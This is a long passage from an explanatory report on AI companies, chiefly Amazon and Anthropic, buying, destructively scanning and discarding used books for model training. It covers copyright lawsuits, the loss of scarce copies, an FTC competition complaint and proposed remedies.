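The next major decision may come from New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI. Outside parties had filed more than 50 briefs by early November, according to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026). One of the main disputes is over market dilution. Kang (2026), writing for Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use, argues in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the theory would spread beyond AI and restrict writers who build on earlier work. The judge does not appear to have ruled on fair use as of early December 2026.

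Four newer suits, which 231 authors filed against Meta in the Northern District of California on 19 October 2026, bear more directly on bought books. In nearly identical complaints, the plaintiffs allege piracy, and also that from about mid-2025 Meta bought printed books in bulk, scanned them and trained its Muse models on the text, in an operation they call Project Vellum. PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs base the claim about bought books on Meta's own answers in related cases. No judge has ruled on these allegations, but they raise a question that the Anthropic settlement left unreviewed: whether a company that buys one copy of a book may legally scan it and train on it.

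If Alsup turned out to be wrong, the damages could be large. The statutory minimum is normally $750 a work, so a company that had scanned two million eligible books would owe at least $1.5 billion. Far fewer books would be eligible in practice, because owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the copyright before the infringement began. Many self-published books and old manuals were probably never registered. Their owners could claim actual losses, but those would usually be tiny. The obscure books that bulk buyers want are therefore among the least likely to lead to an expensive lawsuit.

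### Lawsuits against Amazon

US courts had 139 copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August 2026, according to a map in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). No author or publisher appears to have sued Amazon over scanned books.

Amazon does face a suit over a different model, Nova Reel, which generates short videos. Three YouTube producers, including the company behind the h3h3 channel, filed the proposed class action in Seattle. According to GeekWire, they allege that Amazon used automated tools to download millions of videos and changed its internet addresses to avoid being blocked. They are suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. Printed books have no such locks, so even a win for the YouTubers would have little bearing on VGT3.

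Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2026, arguing that the producers had failed to link it to particular datasets and that their claims were "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. An author who sued over VGT3 would face the same objection, because Amazon has not disclosed which books it scans. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* could show that Anthropic had scanned their books because the lawsuit forced the company to hand over its records. An author suing Amazon would need enough evidence to reach that stage.

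Amazon might also be safer training on printed books it buys than on the e-books it already holds. Publishers supply those e-books for sale on the Kindle, under contracts that limit what Amazon may do with them. In a similar dispute, publishers accuse Google of training Gemini on works they had supplied for Google Books and other services (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). No court had ruled on the claim by July 2026. A second-hand book comes with no contract between the publisher and its new owner, which may help explain why Amazon would scan paper books when it already has a huge stock of e-books.

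### British and European books

Some of the boxes at VGT3 came from London, and bulk buyers have also placed orders with shops in Galway and Berlin. Where a book comes from makes little difference to whether scanning it in Las Vegas is legal, because copyright law generally depends on where the copying happens. For example, Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it lacked evidence that any of the training had happened in Britain.

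A company that did the same work in the UK would be in a much weaker legal position. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to use it for text and data mining (computer analysis of large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research. Buying a book would give Amazon lawful access, but its purpose would still be commercial, even if it destroyed the paper copy afterwards.

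EU law is more permissive. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a business, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For a printed book, the opt-out can be a notice or a public declaration. Penguin Random House began printing a notice in its books in 2024, but a manual from 1991 will not contain one. The directive does not require the company to destroy the original. It does require the company to keep its copies only as long as they are needed for the mining, which would be hard to reconcile with a plan like Anthropic's to store everything forever.

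The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. The act's introductory text says this applies wherever the training took place, but that text does not bind companies by itself. It is therefore unclear whether an opt-out printed in a German book would restrict what Amazon does with a scan made in Nevada.

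## Whether rare books are being lost

Most critics who call the scanning a cultural loss describe the books as rare, but they use the word differently. Some mean old books that collectors pay for, others mean books with few copies for sale, and the most alarming accounts are about the last copy in existence. There is good evidence that bulk buyers take books with few copies for sale, but little evidence that they take valuable old books. Nobody has documented the destruction of a last surviving copy.

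Most of this evidence comes from booksellers who didn't know who was buying, so it describes bulk buyers in general, and little of it is about Amazon. The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026), published before the AirTag story, warned that nobody knew how many of the orders came from AI companies or whether the buyers would destroy the books.

### What the headlines mean by "rare"

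404 Media's July article on the trade had "old books" in its headline, and its August article on Amazon had "rare books". Between the two, the outlet put "rare" in quotation marks in *Behind the Blog*, a column in which the staff discuss their own stories. Maiberg complained there that the July article had spread on X mainly through a post that misrepresented it. The most popular version of the story was that AI companies were shredding the last surviving copies of eighteenth-century texts. SmarterArticles looked for the origin of that claim and found almost no verifiable source.

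Other outlets used "rare" even more loosely. TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity?* has "ultra-rare books" in its full headline, but the article is about books printed before 2022, which includes nearly every book ever printed. The headline also says that AI firms destroy the books "so nobody else can read them", but there is no evidence of that motive. The Week's *AI companies are destroying rare books* describes obscure and specialist titles. HEIST's *Is an Unknown AI Buying Up Rare Berlin Books, Then Destroying Them?* (2026) names three books that a shop in Köpenick sold to Zoom Books, all of which sound like ordinary second-hand stock: a 1980 biography of Bismarck, a screenwriting guide and an illustrated book on birds of prey.

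Midlane (2026), in *Hidden AirTag Exposes Amazon Destroying Rare Books in Bulk to Train AI*, accuses Amazon of destroying rare books in batches. This is close to impossible if "rare" means books that collectors compete for, because no marketplace has a thousand of them ready to ship to one buyer. But if "rare" means scarce, it is quite possible, since a buyer can order one copy each of a thousand titles that hardly anyone stocks. The OECD entry mentions heritage loss but doesn't specify which kind of book.

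Fast Company Middle East suggests that antique and rare books could be especially useful for training because they contain information that other books don't. This argument is sensible for a scarce manual from the 1980s but much weaker for antiques, because their copyright has expired and anyone may put the text online. For example, a developer that wants the text of *Oliver Twist* has no reason to buy a first edition.

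### Old and valuable books

404 Media calls the book that carried the AirTag "a rare book". The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book led to an Amazon book scanning* repeats the description but gives no title, date or price, so readers can't tell whether the book was valuable or merely hard to find. But if only one shop had the book for sale, publishing the title would identify the seller, who feared that exposure would hurt the business.

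The VGT3 worker told 404 Media that some of the books "look like they might be rare" because some titles were "so obscure", and had heard that Amazon orders rare books. The worker's job was to unbox books, not to value them, so the first claim is an impression, and the second is a rumour. Obscurity also suggests scarcity more than value. The papers presented to the British Parliament may have looked like archive material, but the British government has put ISBNs on such papers for decades.

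Booksellers have reported a few orders for collectible copies. Scott Brown sold a $150 first edition of a children's book and received an order for a $90 book that Ray Bradbury had inscribed, and Jessica DuPont's orders included signed poems. Another seller told Brown they had cancelled orders for several books that were "too rare/important/cool to potentially be destroyed". The buyers do not seem to screen out collectible books, but the ones that sellers have named are modern and fairly cheap.

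The Week also repeats a City AM report about a London rare book dealer who received two unusually large enquiries from anonymous buyers, who asked for extra photographs before they ordered. Photographs mostly help a buyer judge a book's condition, so the request would be odd from a company that planned to cut the books up. The buyers may have wanted to check the edition, or they may have had nothing to do with AI.

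The best evidence that old and valuable books are not being lost is that the buyers rely on ISBNs. A book printed in 1790 has no ISBN, so software that orders from a list of ISBNs will never find it. In the passage that FlowingData quotes, one bookseller said the very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN. This is one seller's experience, and Dow Jones describes only a "strong preference" for books with ISBNs, but it is consistent with what other sellers report about publication dates. However, a book with an ISBN can still be rare, since a publisher could have printed only 200 copies of a thesis in 1975 and given it an ISBN.

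Dealers in valuable books have not seen them disappear. Ken Gloss, who owns the Brattle Book Shop in Boston, has had several anonymous orders for obscure titles but none for anything of antique value, according to Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*. Susan Benne said that she and other members of the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America had seen the stories online but had not heard of anyone buying rare books solely to train AI models. Members would be among the first to notice anonymous buyers seeking expensive old books, but they would be less likely to notice heavy buying of scarce academic books from the 1980s, which general second-hand shops sell. Because the buyers hide their identity, a member could also have sold to an AI company without knowing it.

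#### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has told several news organisations that "none of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books". This is easy to believe for antiquarian books, since the company's lawyers defined a book as something with an ISBN. But Anthropic has not said what it means by "rare". Project Panama's stated aim was to scan all the books in the world, and a company can't scan every book with an ISBN without cutting up some that are hard to find. To avoid destroying scarce books, Anthropic would need to check how many copies remain before cutting one, and it has not described doing so. The denial is also in the present tense, so it does not cover what the company did in 2024.

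The Next Web credits Elon Musk's company xAI with a similar commitment. The public evidence for it is Musk's post on X about keeping rare books intact. He did not say how his staff would recognise a rare book.

Amazon has made no such promise, as The Next Web pointed out in August, and the company appears to have added nothing since. Inquisitr's 5 December report repeats Anthropic's denial but includes no statement from Amazon.

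### Books with few copies for sale

Brown's sales are a small but well-documented example. Besides the children's book, the buyers bought a 2006 handbook on analysing metals, a 1981 catalogue of theses on the languages of the Pacific and South-East Asia, and a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, the Indonesian half of New Guinea. Brown said that one of the four books was still in print, but that he had the only copies of two others on the market. The three reference works sold for about $289 in total, or $96 each, compared with an average of about $13 for DuPont's orders.

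Not every obscure book is scarce. Rhiannon Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books* reports that Charlie Becker, a bookseller in Houston, received orders mostly for ordinary non-fiction from the 1970s to the 1990s, including an outdated guide to Denver and a manual for a defunct word processor. Piper calls such books cheap and plentiful. Yet a bookseller had told Tech Brew that few copies were left of books such as a 1991 manual for Corel WordPerfect. Booksellers' impressions of scarcity are often imprecise. In this case, the title must be slightly wrong, because Corel did not own WordPerfect until 1996, so nobody can look up how many copies are for sale.

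#### How a few buyers can empty the market

Suppose that four companies each want one copy of every book with an ISBN. Four is a realistic number, because Anthropic and Amazon both scan printed books, authors accuse Meta of doing the same, and Musk's post suggests that his staff have books to scan too. They can also buy from the same stock, wherever it is. The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) reports that Anthropic acquired large shipments of used books across Europe through scanning companies such as Datamation.

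The table shows what happens to three titles. The middle row uses an example from Derek Walker, who owns McNaughtan's bookshop in Edinburgh. In his example, a publisher printed 100 copies of an academic text and libraries hold 75 of them. That leaves at most 25 outside libraries, and the table assumes that all of them are for sale.

| Title | Copies for sale at first | After each company takes one | After each company takes two |
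|---|---|---|---|
| Common paperback | 500 | 496 | 492 |
| Walker's academic text | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| Scarce local history | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody would notice the loss of four copies of a common paperback, but the local history would sell out before the fourth company got a copy. If that company's software keeps searching, it will buy the next copy any shop lists, perhaps years later and before a human reader sees it.

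The last column accounts for duplicates. It doesn't apply if the duplicates VGT3 rejects reach the vendors in good condition, because the books can then return to the market. If Amazon pulps them, each mistaken order destroys another copy without adding any text to the collection.

Buying every copy for sale would matter little if it happened to only a few titles, but the companies are buying on a very large scale. Suppose the four companies each try to buy one copy of the same two million titles, and 1% of those titles have four copies or fewer for sale. The companies would then buy every available copy of 20,000 titles. The 1% is a guess, but the result is consistent with Brown's opinion that AI companies could easily exhaust the supply of tens of thousands of scarce books.

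The four companies could avoid most of this destruction by sharing scans, since they would need to cut up only one copy of each book. But Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning partly because the company kept the files to itself. A company that gave its scans to a competitor could no longer make that argument, so each has a legal as well as a commercial reason to buy and destroy its own copy.

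Common books may also run out first. According to The Next Web, Amazon employees wrote on a forum that VGT3 ran short of books earlier in 2026, and at one point had none left to scan. Demand has spread from very large dealers to small, specialised shops, which also suggests that common books are running out. If buyers keep working through the list of ISBNs, a growing share of the books they still need will be scarce.

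The copies for sale are only some of those that survive. Far more books are in private homes than on bookselling sites, and some owners will sell when they see prices rise. When no copies are for sale, it is a serious nuisance for a researcher who needs the book this year, but it doesn't mean the book is lost.

### The last surviving copy

Walker has sold the only known copy of an eighteenth-century edition, and he told the BBC that it would be a much bigger problem if somebody bought a book like that to destroy it. He did not say that this had happened to the copy he sold, which would be too old to have an ISBN. Tim White, of the Australian shop Books for Cooks, said in an interview that The Next Web summarised that he would not mourn a $20 book with half a million copies in Australia, but he called the destruction of a one-off "horrific". Allan Stypeck, who owns Second Story Books in the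 Washington area, worried that he might be selling the last copy of a scarce title.

A London bookseller was less worried, telling Westminster Extra's *‘AI behemoths’ buy books no one wants*, "It's not like someone's buying the last copy and destroying it." He is probably right about most of his orders. But a bookseller can see only how many other copies are for sale. If a shop has the only copy on the market, it can't tell whether there are others in people's homes.

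Libraries are the main protection against complete loss. American law has long required publishers to send two copies of each new book to the Library of Congress, and British publishers must send at least one to the British Library. Most books with an ISBN are therefore likely to survive in a library somewhere, and Brown expects this of almost all the books that AI companies cut up. Libraries hold 75 copies of Walker's academic text, so it would be safe even if buyers took all the others.

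The protection is weakest for self-published books, product manuals and pamphlets from local societies, which Maiberg says are among the books that buyers want. Many of their publishers never sent a copy to a library, and libraries do not keep everything they receive. The VGT3 worker also saw used books that seemed to come from library clearances. If so, Amazon is buying from the stock that would replace the copies it destroys. However, a library would usually clear out books that other libraries also hold.

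Nobody outside the companies can check whether they have destroyed the last copy of a book, because none of them has published a list of the books it has cut up. With a list, a librarian could look up each title in WorldCat, a shared catalogue of library collections, and see within seconds how many libraries have it. Goldin (2026), who trained as a librarian, argues in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* that nobody can prove the loss or trace it to whoever caused it, because no record shows which titles the companies took. That is true of public records, but the companies almost certainly have private ones. Anthropic made a catalogue of its scanned books, and Amazon could hardly weed out duplicates without a list of what it already has.

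So the lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that no last copy has been destroyed. With millions of books cut up, some of them self-published, it would not be surprising if a few were the last copies of books so little known that nobody had counted how many were left.

### What a scan does not keep

A scan of a book's pages keeps the words and usually the pictures, but not the binding, and it may miss things stuck or written inside the covers. SmarterArticles cites guidance from the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions on the evidence of ownership in physical copies, such as bookplates, signatures, library stamps and the codes that booksellers pencil inside. Historians use these marks to trace who owned a book and how it moved from place to place. Notes in the margins can show how a reader understood an argument or whether a recipe failed.

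A good scanner would capture a note in the margin, but the companies have no reason to keep it. Anthropic's engineers removed page numbers and other repeated text before training, and handwritten notes would be just as unwanted in the training data. Historians might also want to examine the paper and ink, which a scan can't replace.

How much a book's destruction matters depends on the copy. A sealed Japanese paperback has no previous owner or notes, and thousands of identical copies may exist. The Bradbury book had a unique inscription to a man Brown had known. The bookseller who planted the AirTag told 404 Media that a rare book's worth is partly historical and sentimental, while the AI companies want only a string of words. But Mike Floreani, the Texan lawyer who sells books online, categorically denied that his unsold stock consisted of cultural artefacts.

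Piper objects that people treat "not rare" as if it meant "doesn't matter". A Denver travel guide is evidence of what ordinary people bought and read in a given decade, and Piper argues that destroying such books in large numbers gradually destroys that evidence, even if no single copy is important. The argument is sound but incomplete, because historians need only a few copies of each edition in places where they can find them. Whether those copies remain again depends on the numbers that nobody has published.

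#### Checking the file against the book

A scan can also be fully checked only against the paper book. If a company finds a page missing from the file after the book has gone to the paper mill, it needs another copy, and a scarce title may have none for sale. The company would also need another copy to tell whether a smudged number in a table is a 3 or an 8.

For now, outsiders cannot find such errors, because the scans are private. Nobody can borrow or quote from a file in Amazon's collection, and a researcher who asked whether Amazon had a particular book would be unlikely to get an answer. Copyright also keeps the files private. US copyright in a book from 1975 generally lasts until the end of 2070, and a company that put its scan online before then would lose the legal protection that Alsup gave to internal copies. The company could release the scan after that date only if it still had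 the file. Anthropic planned to store its scans forever, but a company can change its plans, delete files or go bankrupt, and it has no duty to the public to preserve them.

Training a model on a book may extend the book's influence, but it doesn't preserve the book. Melanie Walsh, who teaches information science at the University of Washington, told the *New Yorker* that an obscure academic book might have more impact as part of Claude than it would otherwise have, according to *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?* (Bruggeman, 2026). That may well be true of a book that nobody has opened in 20 years. But a model is worst at recalling material that appeared only once in its training data, and a user who gets an answer based on the 1975 checklist has no way to look up the page. Anthropic also trained on only part of its library, so some books may have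 reached neither a reader nor a model.

### Pulped novels, library discards and *Double Fold*

People who defend the scanning often point out that the book trade and libraries already destroy huge numbers of books. Publishers routinely pulp unsold stock. Builders of the M6 Toll, an English motorway that opened in 2003, mixed about 2.5 million pulped romance novels into its surface. The largest target in Anthropic's scanning proposals was lower, at two million books in six months.

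A publisher pulps thousands of copies of the same novel after selling thousands more, while a company working through the ISBN list takes one or two copies of each of a million titles. A million copies of a bestseller can be pulped without making it hard to find. "The world no longer needs five million copies of The Da Vinci Code," Stuart Manley of Barter Books said. The risk from AI companies is to titles with only a few copies left, because taking one or two could remove most of what remains.

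Library discards are a closer comparison, because libraries remove single copies of many different titles. Librarians call this weeding, and do it to make room for books that people will borrow. Bruggeman quotes Matthew Battles, then a Harvard librarian, who wrote about two decades ago that major libraries were selling, pulping or storing books "by the millions of volumes". Bruggeman resold books from library and estate sales from age 16 until the middle of graduate school. He took home 500 or 600 at a time and found that 60% to 70% were not worth listing. Books left unsold at the end of a sale went to a landfill or a recycler.

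He concludes that a 2012 guide to Italian wine may do more good in a training set than in a bookseller's basement. The defence is strong for a book like that, which would otherwise have been thrown away, but weaker for a book that a shop was offering for $96.

Goldin replies that older forms of destruction were at least visible. People knew they were losing books when a censor burned them or a library let its roof leak, but nobody watching the AI companies' anonymous orders could tell. This exaggerates the difference, because one of the best-known American cases, which Bruggeman cites, was also quiet. Administrators at the San Francisco Public Library sent a few hundred thousand books to a landfill because their new building was too small, and the public heard about it because librarians told the novelist Nicholson Baker. If the total was 200,000, a contractor at the top rate in Anthropic's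 proposals, about 11,000 books a day, would cut up the same number in less than three weeks.

Baker told that story in *Double Fold* (2001), a book about American libraries that microfilmed their old newspapers and then got rid of the originals. Many librarians believed that old paper was about to crumble, but Baker argued that most of it would have lasted. Staff often cut bound volumes apart to photograph them faster. Libraries then threw the pages away or sold them to dealers, who split them up. According to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, many of these newspapers are now rarer than the Gutenberg Bible, of which about 50 copies survive, and some no longer exist on paper anywhere.

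Bruggeman cites *Double Fold* as proof that Americans have panicked about the end of books before. But Baker's evidence about newspapers supports the critics more. Newspapers were once among the most common printed items in the country. Each library that discarded its set could assume that another library still had one, and after enough libraries discarded theirs, none were left. AI companies could cause the same loss if each destroys "only one copy" of a scarce title without telling the others.

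The comparison also has limits, because the newspapers that disappeared were often held by only a handful of libraries to begin with, while most books with an ISBN had larger print runs and more owners. Books also disappear through neglect. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten recalled advertisements at the back of novels from 1911 for titles that nobody can now find, and blamed loss of interest rather than librarians. The same reader was grateful to Project Gutenberg, a free online library, for copies of old books that were otherwise hard to get. Microfilm was often blurred and unpleasant to use, but libraries would let anyone read it, whereas Anthropic and Amazon have not opened their scans to the public.

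## The competition complaint and the proposed remedies

On 21 August 2026, four days after 404 Media's first article on VGT3, more than a dozen American campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate AI companies that buy, scan and destroy books. The FTC enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. The Demand Progress Education Fund led the coalition, which included the Consumer Federation of America and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books*.

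The groups' letter, Demand Progress Education Fund's *AI Industry's "Hoard-and-Destroy" Practice of Bulk Acquiring and Destroying Physical Books* (2026), argues that a company that scans a scarce book and then destroys it also keeps the text from its competitors. The groups see this as part of a pattern in which large AI companies hire away the founders of smaller rivals, make exclusive deals for computing power, and sign contracts that close off other training data. They want the FTC to find out how many books the companies have destroyed, how many were among the last surviving copies, and whether the practice shuts out rivals, researchers and the public. They do not ask for limits on how companies train models.

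The letter is mainly about Anthropic's Project Panama, and Amazon appears in its argument only as a provider of cloud computing. Kate Oh, an adviser to the Demand Progress Education Fund, named both companies in a statement the same day, according to Common Dreams (2026).

### What counts as unfair competition

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition" but does not define them. Congress wanted the FTC to be able to act against conduct that other competition laws missed. Lawyers still disagree about how far the phrase extends. In November 2022 the FTC, then under a Democratic chair, claimed in a policy statement that it need not always define a market or prove market power. Courts have been stricter. In *Ethyl*, a 1984 case about lead additives for petrol, an appeals court required evidence such as an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of a legitimate business reason.

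The groups rely on a theory that economists call raising rivals' costs. A company can gain by raising the price of something its competitors need, even if its own costs also rise, as long as its competitors' costs rise more. In the early twentieth century, for example, the aluminium maker Alcoa got power companies to promise not to supply electricity to other aluminium producers. When rivals cannot get what they need at any reasonable price, economists call this input foreclosure.

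The argument about books is that the supply of text written before generative AI is fixed. A large company buys scarce titles, scans them, destroys the paper and keeps the files private. A later competitor has to pay more for the remaining copies or do without them, so its models are worse, and the large company faces less competition.

Demand Progress Education Fund and its allies expected AI companies to cite Judge Alsup's ruling that Anthropic's scanning was fair use. They answer, correctly, that fair use is a defence against a copyright claim and that nobody had asked Alsup about competition. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), which they cite, the Supreme Court let the FTC challenge a drug company's payments to would-be competitors even though the company held a patent.

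### Whether destroying a copy keeps it from a rival

A competitor loses access to a copy when Amazon buys it, whether Amazon then destroys the book or keeps it in a warehouse. The destruction therefore affects competition only if Amazon would otherwise have resold the book or given it away, which is doubtful for many slow-selling titles.

ITIF's *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026) summarizes an article by Jack Nicastro in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which objects that a rival can usually buy another copy, that publishers can print more, and that plenty of other training data exists. ITIF is a Washington think tank that gets some of its funding from technology companies. The objection about reprints is reasonable for a book whose publisher is still in business and has kept a file, but weak for a 1991 software manual whose publisher has disappeared. The groups had already limited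 their claim to cases where a reprint is impractical or impossible.

Library copies are less useful to a rival developer than to a reader, because the developer would need the library's permission to scan them and could not use Alsup's argument that it had bought each book and replaced it with a file. Some libraries might still agree. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic considered approaching the New York Public Library and others for its own programme.

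The argument could therefore hold for a title with very few copies for sale, no digital text, no willing library and no publisher to grant a licence. Self-published books, product manuals and local pamphlets are the most likely examples. If there were 20,000 such titles, or 1% of two million, and each had 133,000 tokens, they would contain about 2.7 billion tokens in total. That is less than 0.02% of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3. Some would contain facts available nowhere else, but customers seem unlikely to choose one AI model over another because of them, so a rival could easily do without these titles.

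### Market power and motive

To prove monopolisation under ordinary antitrust law, the FTC would have to show that one company had power over a market and had used the books to gain or keep that power. Amazon's Nova is one of several competing model families. Several AI companies seem to be buying the same titles, each for its own use, and there is no evidence that they agreed to keep books from anyone else.

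Amazon has more power over the sale of second-hand books because it owns AbeBooks and runs its own marketplace. The complaint would be much stronger if Amazon used rivals' orders on those sites to decide what to buy first, but nobody appears to have accused it of this.

There is little evidence on prices. The groups say that books from before generative AI "command a premium", but Jessica DuPont's bulk orders averaged about $13 a book, and she had raised her prices by only 10%. According to ITIF's summary, Nicastro finds no evidence that AI companies have used their buying power to push prices up. If prices doubled, a start-up that wanted two million books would pay about $52 million instead of $26 million, while a company that had bought early would pay nothing more. The extra $26 million could matter to a start-up, although the start-up could spend the money on other data instead.

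Even then, the FTC would face an awkward precedent. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill that had closed accused a larger competitor of bidding up log prices to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court held that the sawmill had to prove that the competitor had paid so much for logs that it sold its timber at a loss, and that the competitor was likely to recover the loss later. Nobody has alleged anything similar about books, though the FTC could argue that Section 5 requires less proof.

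The motive is also difficult to prove. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said that companies such as Anthropic want to "destroy as much purely human-created work as they can" (Dunavin, 2026, *Murphy says AI companies are destroying rare books*). The way the companies buy books suggests otherwise. A company that wanted to keep books from its rivals would buy every copy of a scarce title, but staff at VGT3 reportedly weed out duplicates.

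An internal Anthropic document quoted by Brown gives a more ordinary reason: "books will be cut to provide cost effective conversion". Saving storage space is another plausible reason, as a million books would stretch for close to twenty miles, according to an estimate by Chuck Roberts, who owns the second-hand dealer Wonder Book. Since Alsup's ruling, legal caution may also be a reason.

The groups' best evidence is Anthropic's own statement that no competitor had its dataset, which shows that Anthropic valued having something its competitors lacked. But most companies want that, and Anthropic was arguing to keep its scans secret. The scans would have been just as exclusive if Anthropic had kept the paper copies.

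The groups have a much better case for asking the FTC to gather facts. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question five companies, including Amazon and Anthropic, about partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study could establish which companies buy books, through whom, and whether they check for scarce copies. But the FTC can't disclose confidential business information, so the public might see only totals.

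### What has happened since August

It is unclear whether the FTC has replied to the groups. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so it could have opened one without announcing it. Its stated priorities make an investigation less likely. In a March speech, Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said the agency was concentrating on "pocketbook issues" such as returning money to misled consumers. However, that bureau does not handle competition cases, and Axios notes that the FTC has also signalled concern about the dominance of large technology companies.

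No bill in Congress appears to deal with the destruction of books. WritersWeekly's *Send this letter to your representative or senator* offers a template for demanding one. The template describes Anthropic's purchases as millions of "old and rare books", but the court record supports only the number, not "old and rare". Congress has not settled the broader copyright questions either, according to Giella (2026) in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

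The Irish Writers Union told a parliamentary committee in Ireland that technology firms had bought around two million used books to scan and destroy. Entangled Text's *Irish Writers Union tells lawmakers AI firms bought 2 million used books* (2026), a post on a writing-software company's blog, reported the testimony in November. The figure matches the upper target in Anthropic's scanning proposals, so the union may have mistaken that target for the number of books actually bought.

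Amazon does not appear to have announced any change to its buying. The marketplaces do not seem to have required bulk buyers to identify themselves either, since the anonymous orders Inquisitr describes were still arriving in early December. The wholesaler Ingram, however, offered in January not to sell its client publishers' books to AI companies.

### Keeping the paper

Critics have suggested several ways to reduce the damage, though few have worked out the details. The table gives rough costs for two million books. The purchase price is the average from DuPont's orders, and the scanning figure is the estimated extra labour cost of photographing a 300-page book, excluding equipment. The share of scarce books is a guess. The licence fee comes from a 2024 deal in which the publisher HarperCollins granted a three-year licence to train AI on some of its non-fiction.

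| Measure | Assumed cost per book | Cost for two million books |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the books second-hand | $13 | $26 million |
| Photographing every book instead of cutting it | $3.50 extra | $7 million |
| Photographing only the scarcest 1% | $3.50 extra | $70,000 |
| Licensing every title | $5,000 | $10 billion |

Brown argues that Anthropic should have used non-destructive scanning, which he thinks would have cost "a few extra million". Elon Musk made a similar argument about cost, and SmarterArticles agrees with it, saying the difference is trivial compared with a training budget of billions. Commercial prices suggest a larger difference. Scanning services' published prices range from about ten cents to £1.50 a page, or $30 to £450 for a 300-page book. Services that cut the books are near the bottom of that range, and those that photograph bound books are near the top. A company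 scanning millions of books would presumably pay much less, but the extra cost could still be several times the $7 million in the table.

Scanning a book without destroying it also saves the book only if the company then keeps it or finds someone else to take it. If the company keeps it, the main legal obstacle is that the company can no longer argue that the file simply replaced the paper copy, though it would have other defences.

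A scarcity check would be cheaper because it would limit the extra work to the books that need it. A company could look up each book's ISBN in the library catalogue WorldCat when staff scan its barcode on arrival, and set aside any title that fewer than, say, five libraries hold. Even if each scarce book cost $100 more to handle, 20,000 of them would add $2 million.

The check would make mistakes. A reprint with its own ISBN might look scarce when the text is common, but the company would then only spend a little more than necessary. Worse, the check would miss a unique copy of a common book, such as the one Ray Bradbury inscribed, because the catalogue counts titles and someone would have to open the book to find the inscription.

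#### Giving books or scans to libraries

Musk asked his staff to scan rare books gently and put them in a library. Cottrill Research's *This Is Troubling* notes that nobody can reassemble the books after they are cut, so a company would have to decide before cutting a book whether to preserve it for a library. Libraries would turn down most of what the companies offered, but they would be more likely to accept a scarce title they did not already own.

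Demand Progress Education Fund objects that the companies have closed off public access to the text of the scanned books and could alter or delete it without anyone noticing. Depositing a copy of each scan with a library would address much of that objection, although the groups do not propose it in their letter. At 100 megabytes each, two million scans would fit on ten large hard drives.

Copyright is the main obstacle. Alsup approved Anthropic's scans partly because the company had not shared them. But an appeals court ruled in 2014 that HathiTrust, the university libraries' digital archive, could use scans of library books for text searches and give readers with disabilities access to the full text. A company could deposit its scans on similar terms, and the archive could open each one when the book's copyright expires. This would protect the text if the company went bankrupt, but it would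 not help a rival developer train a model. Helping rivals would require letting them copy the files, which is much harder to defend.

### Disclosing titles and buyers

A published list of destroyed titles would supply the record that Goldin finds missing. Librarians could use it to look for other copies before those are lost too, and companies might be more careful to avoid embarrassment. Publishing the list would take little work if, as seems likely, the companies already keep one for themselves.

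The companies would resist because competitors could use a list to decide what to buy, and authors could use it to decide whom to sue. Yet the settlement of the piracy claims came with a searchable list of the pirated works, so disclosure on that scale is practical. A company that wanted to avoid publicity could give its list to a library organisation in confidence.

The TRAIN Act, one of the bills Giella describes, would let copyright owners who suspect that a developer trained on their work demand the relevant records. An author could use it to learn whether Amazon had scanned a particular book, but a librarian worried about a scarce pamphlet could use it only if the library owned the copyright.

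If booksellers were told who the buyer was, they could decline to sell a book. The groups behind the FTC letter complain that intermediaries make the trade "opaque by design", but they do not draft a rule. A bill in Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, has a similar aim for the web. It would fine AI companies up to $53,000 each time their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, hid their identity (Stan, 2026, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*). About 300 publishers lobbied for the bill in September. It would not apply to purchases of printed books.

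No law makes book buyers reveal their plans, as SmarterArticles points out, but a marketplace could require them to in its terms. The rule would have to cover the final user, because otherwise a forwarding company could give its own name. It would also need to let sellers refuse an order without losing their rating. Buyers might then face higher prices, and some shops would lose sales they depend on. Amazon owns AbeBooks, so if AbeBooks adopted the rule, Amazon would be setting terms for buyers like itself.

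### Licensing from publishers

Writers' organisations mostly want AI companies to ask permission and pay. In Australia, authors and publishers were among 36 groups that launched a petition, Not AI's to Take, to demand this for all AI training, according to Entangled Text. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warned that unlicensed, unrestricted AI training could destroy the ecosystem for books, a warning TechRadar used as the title of its article.

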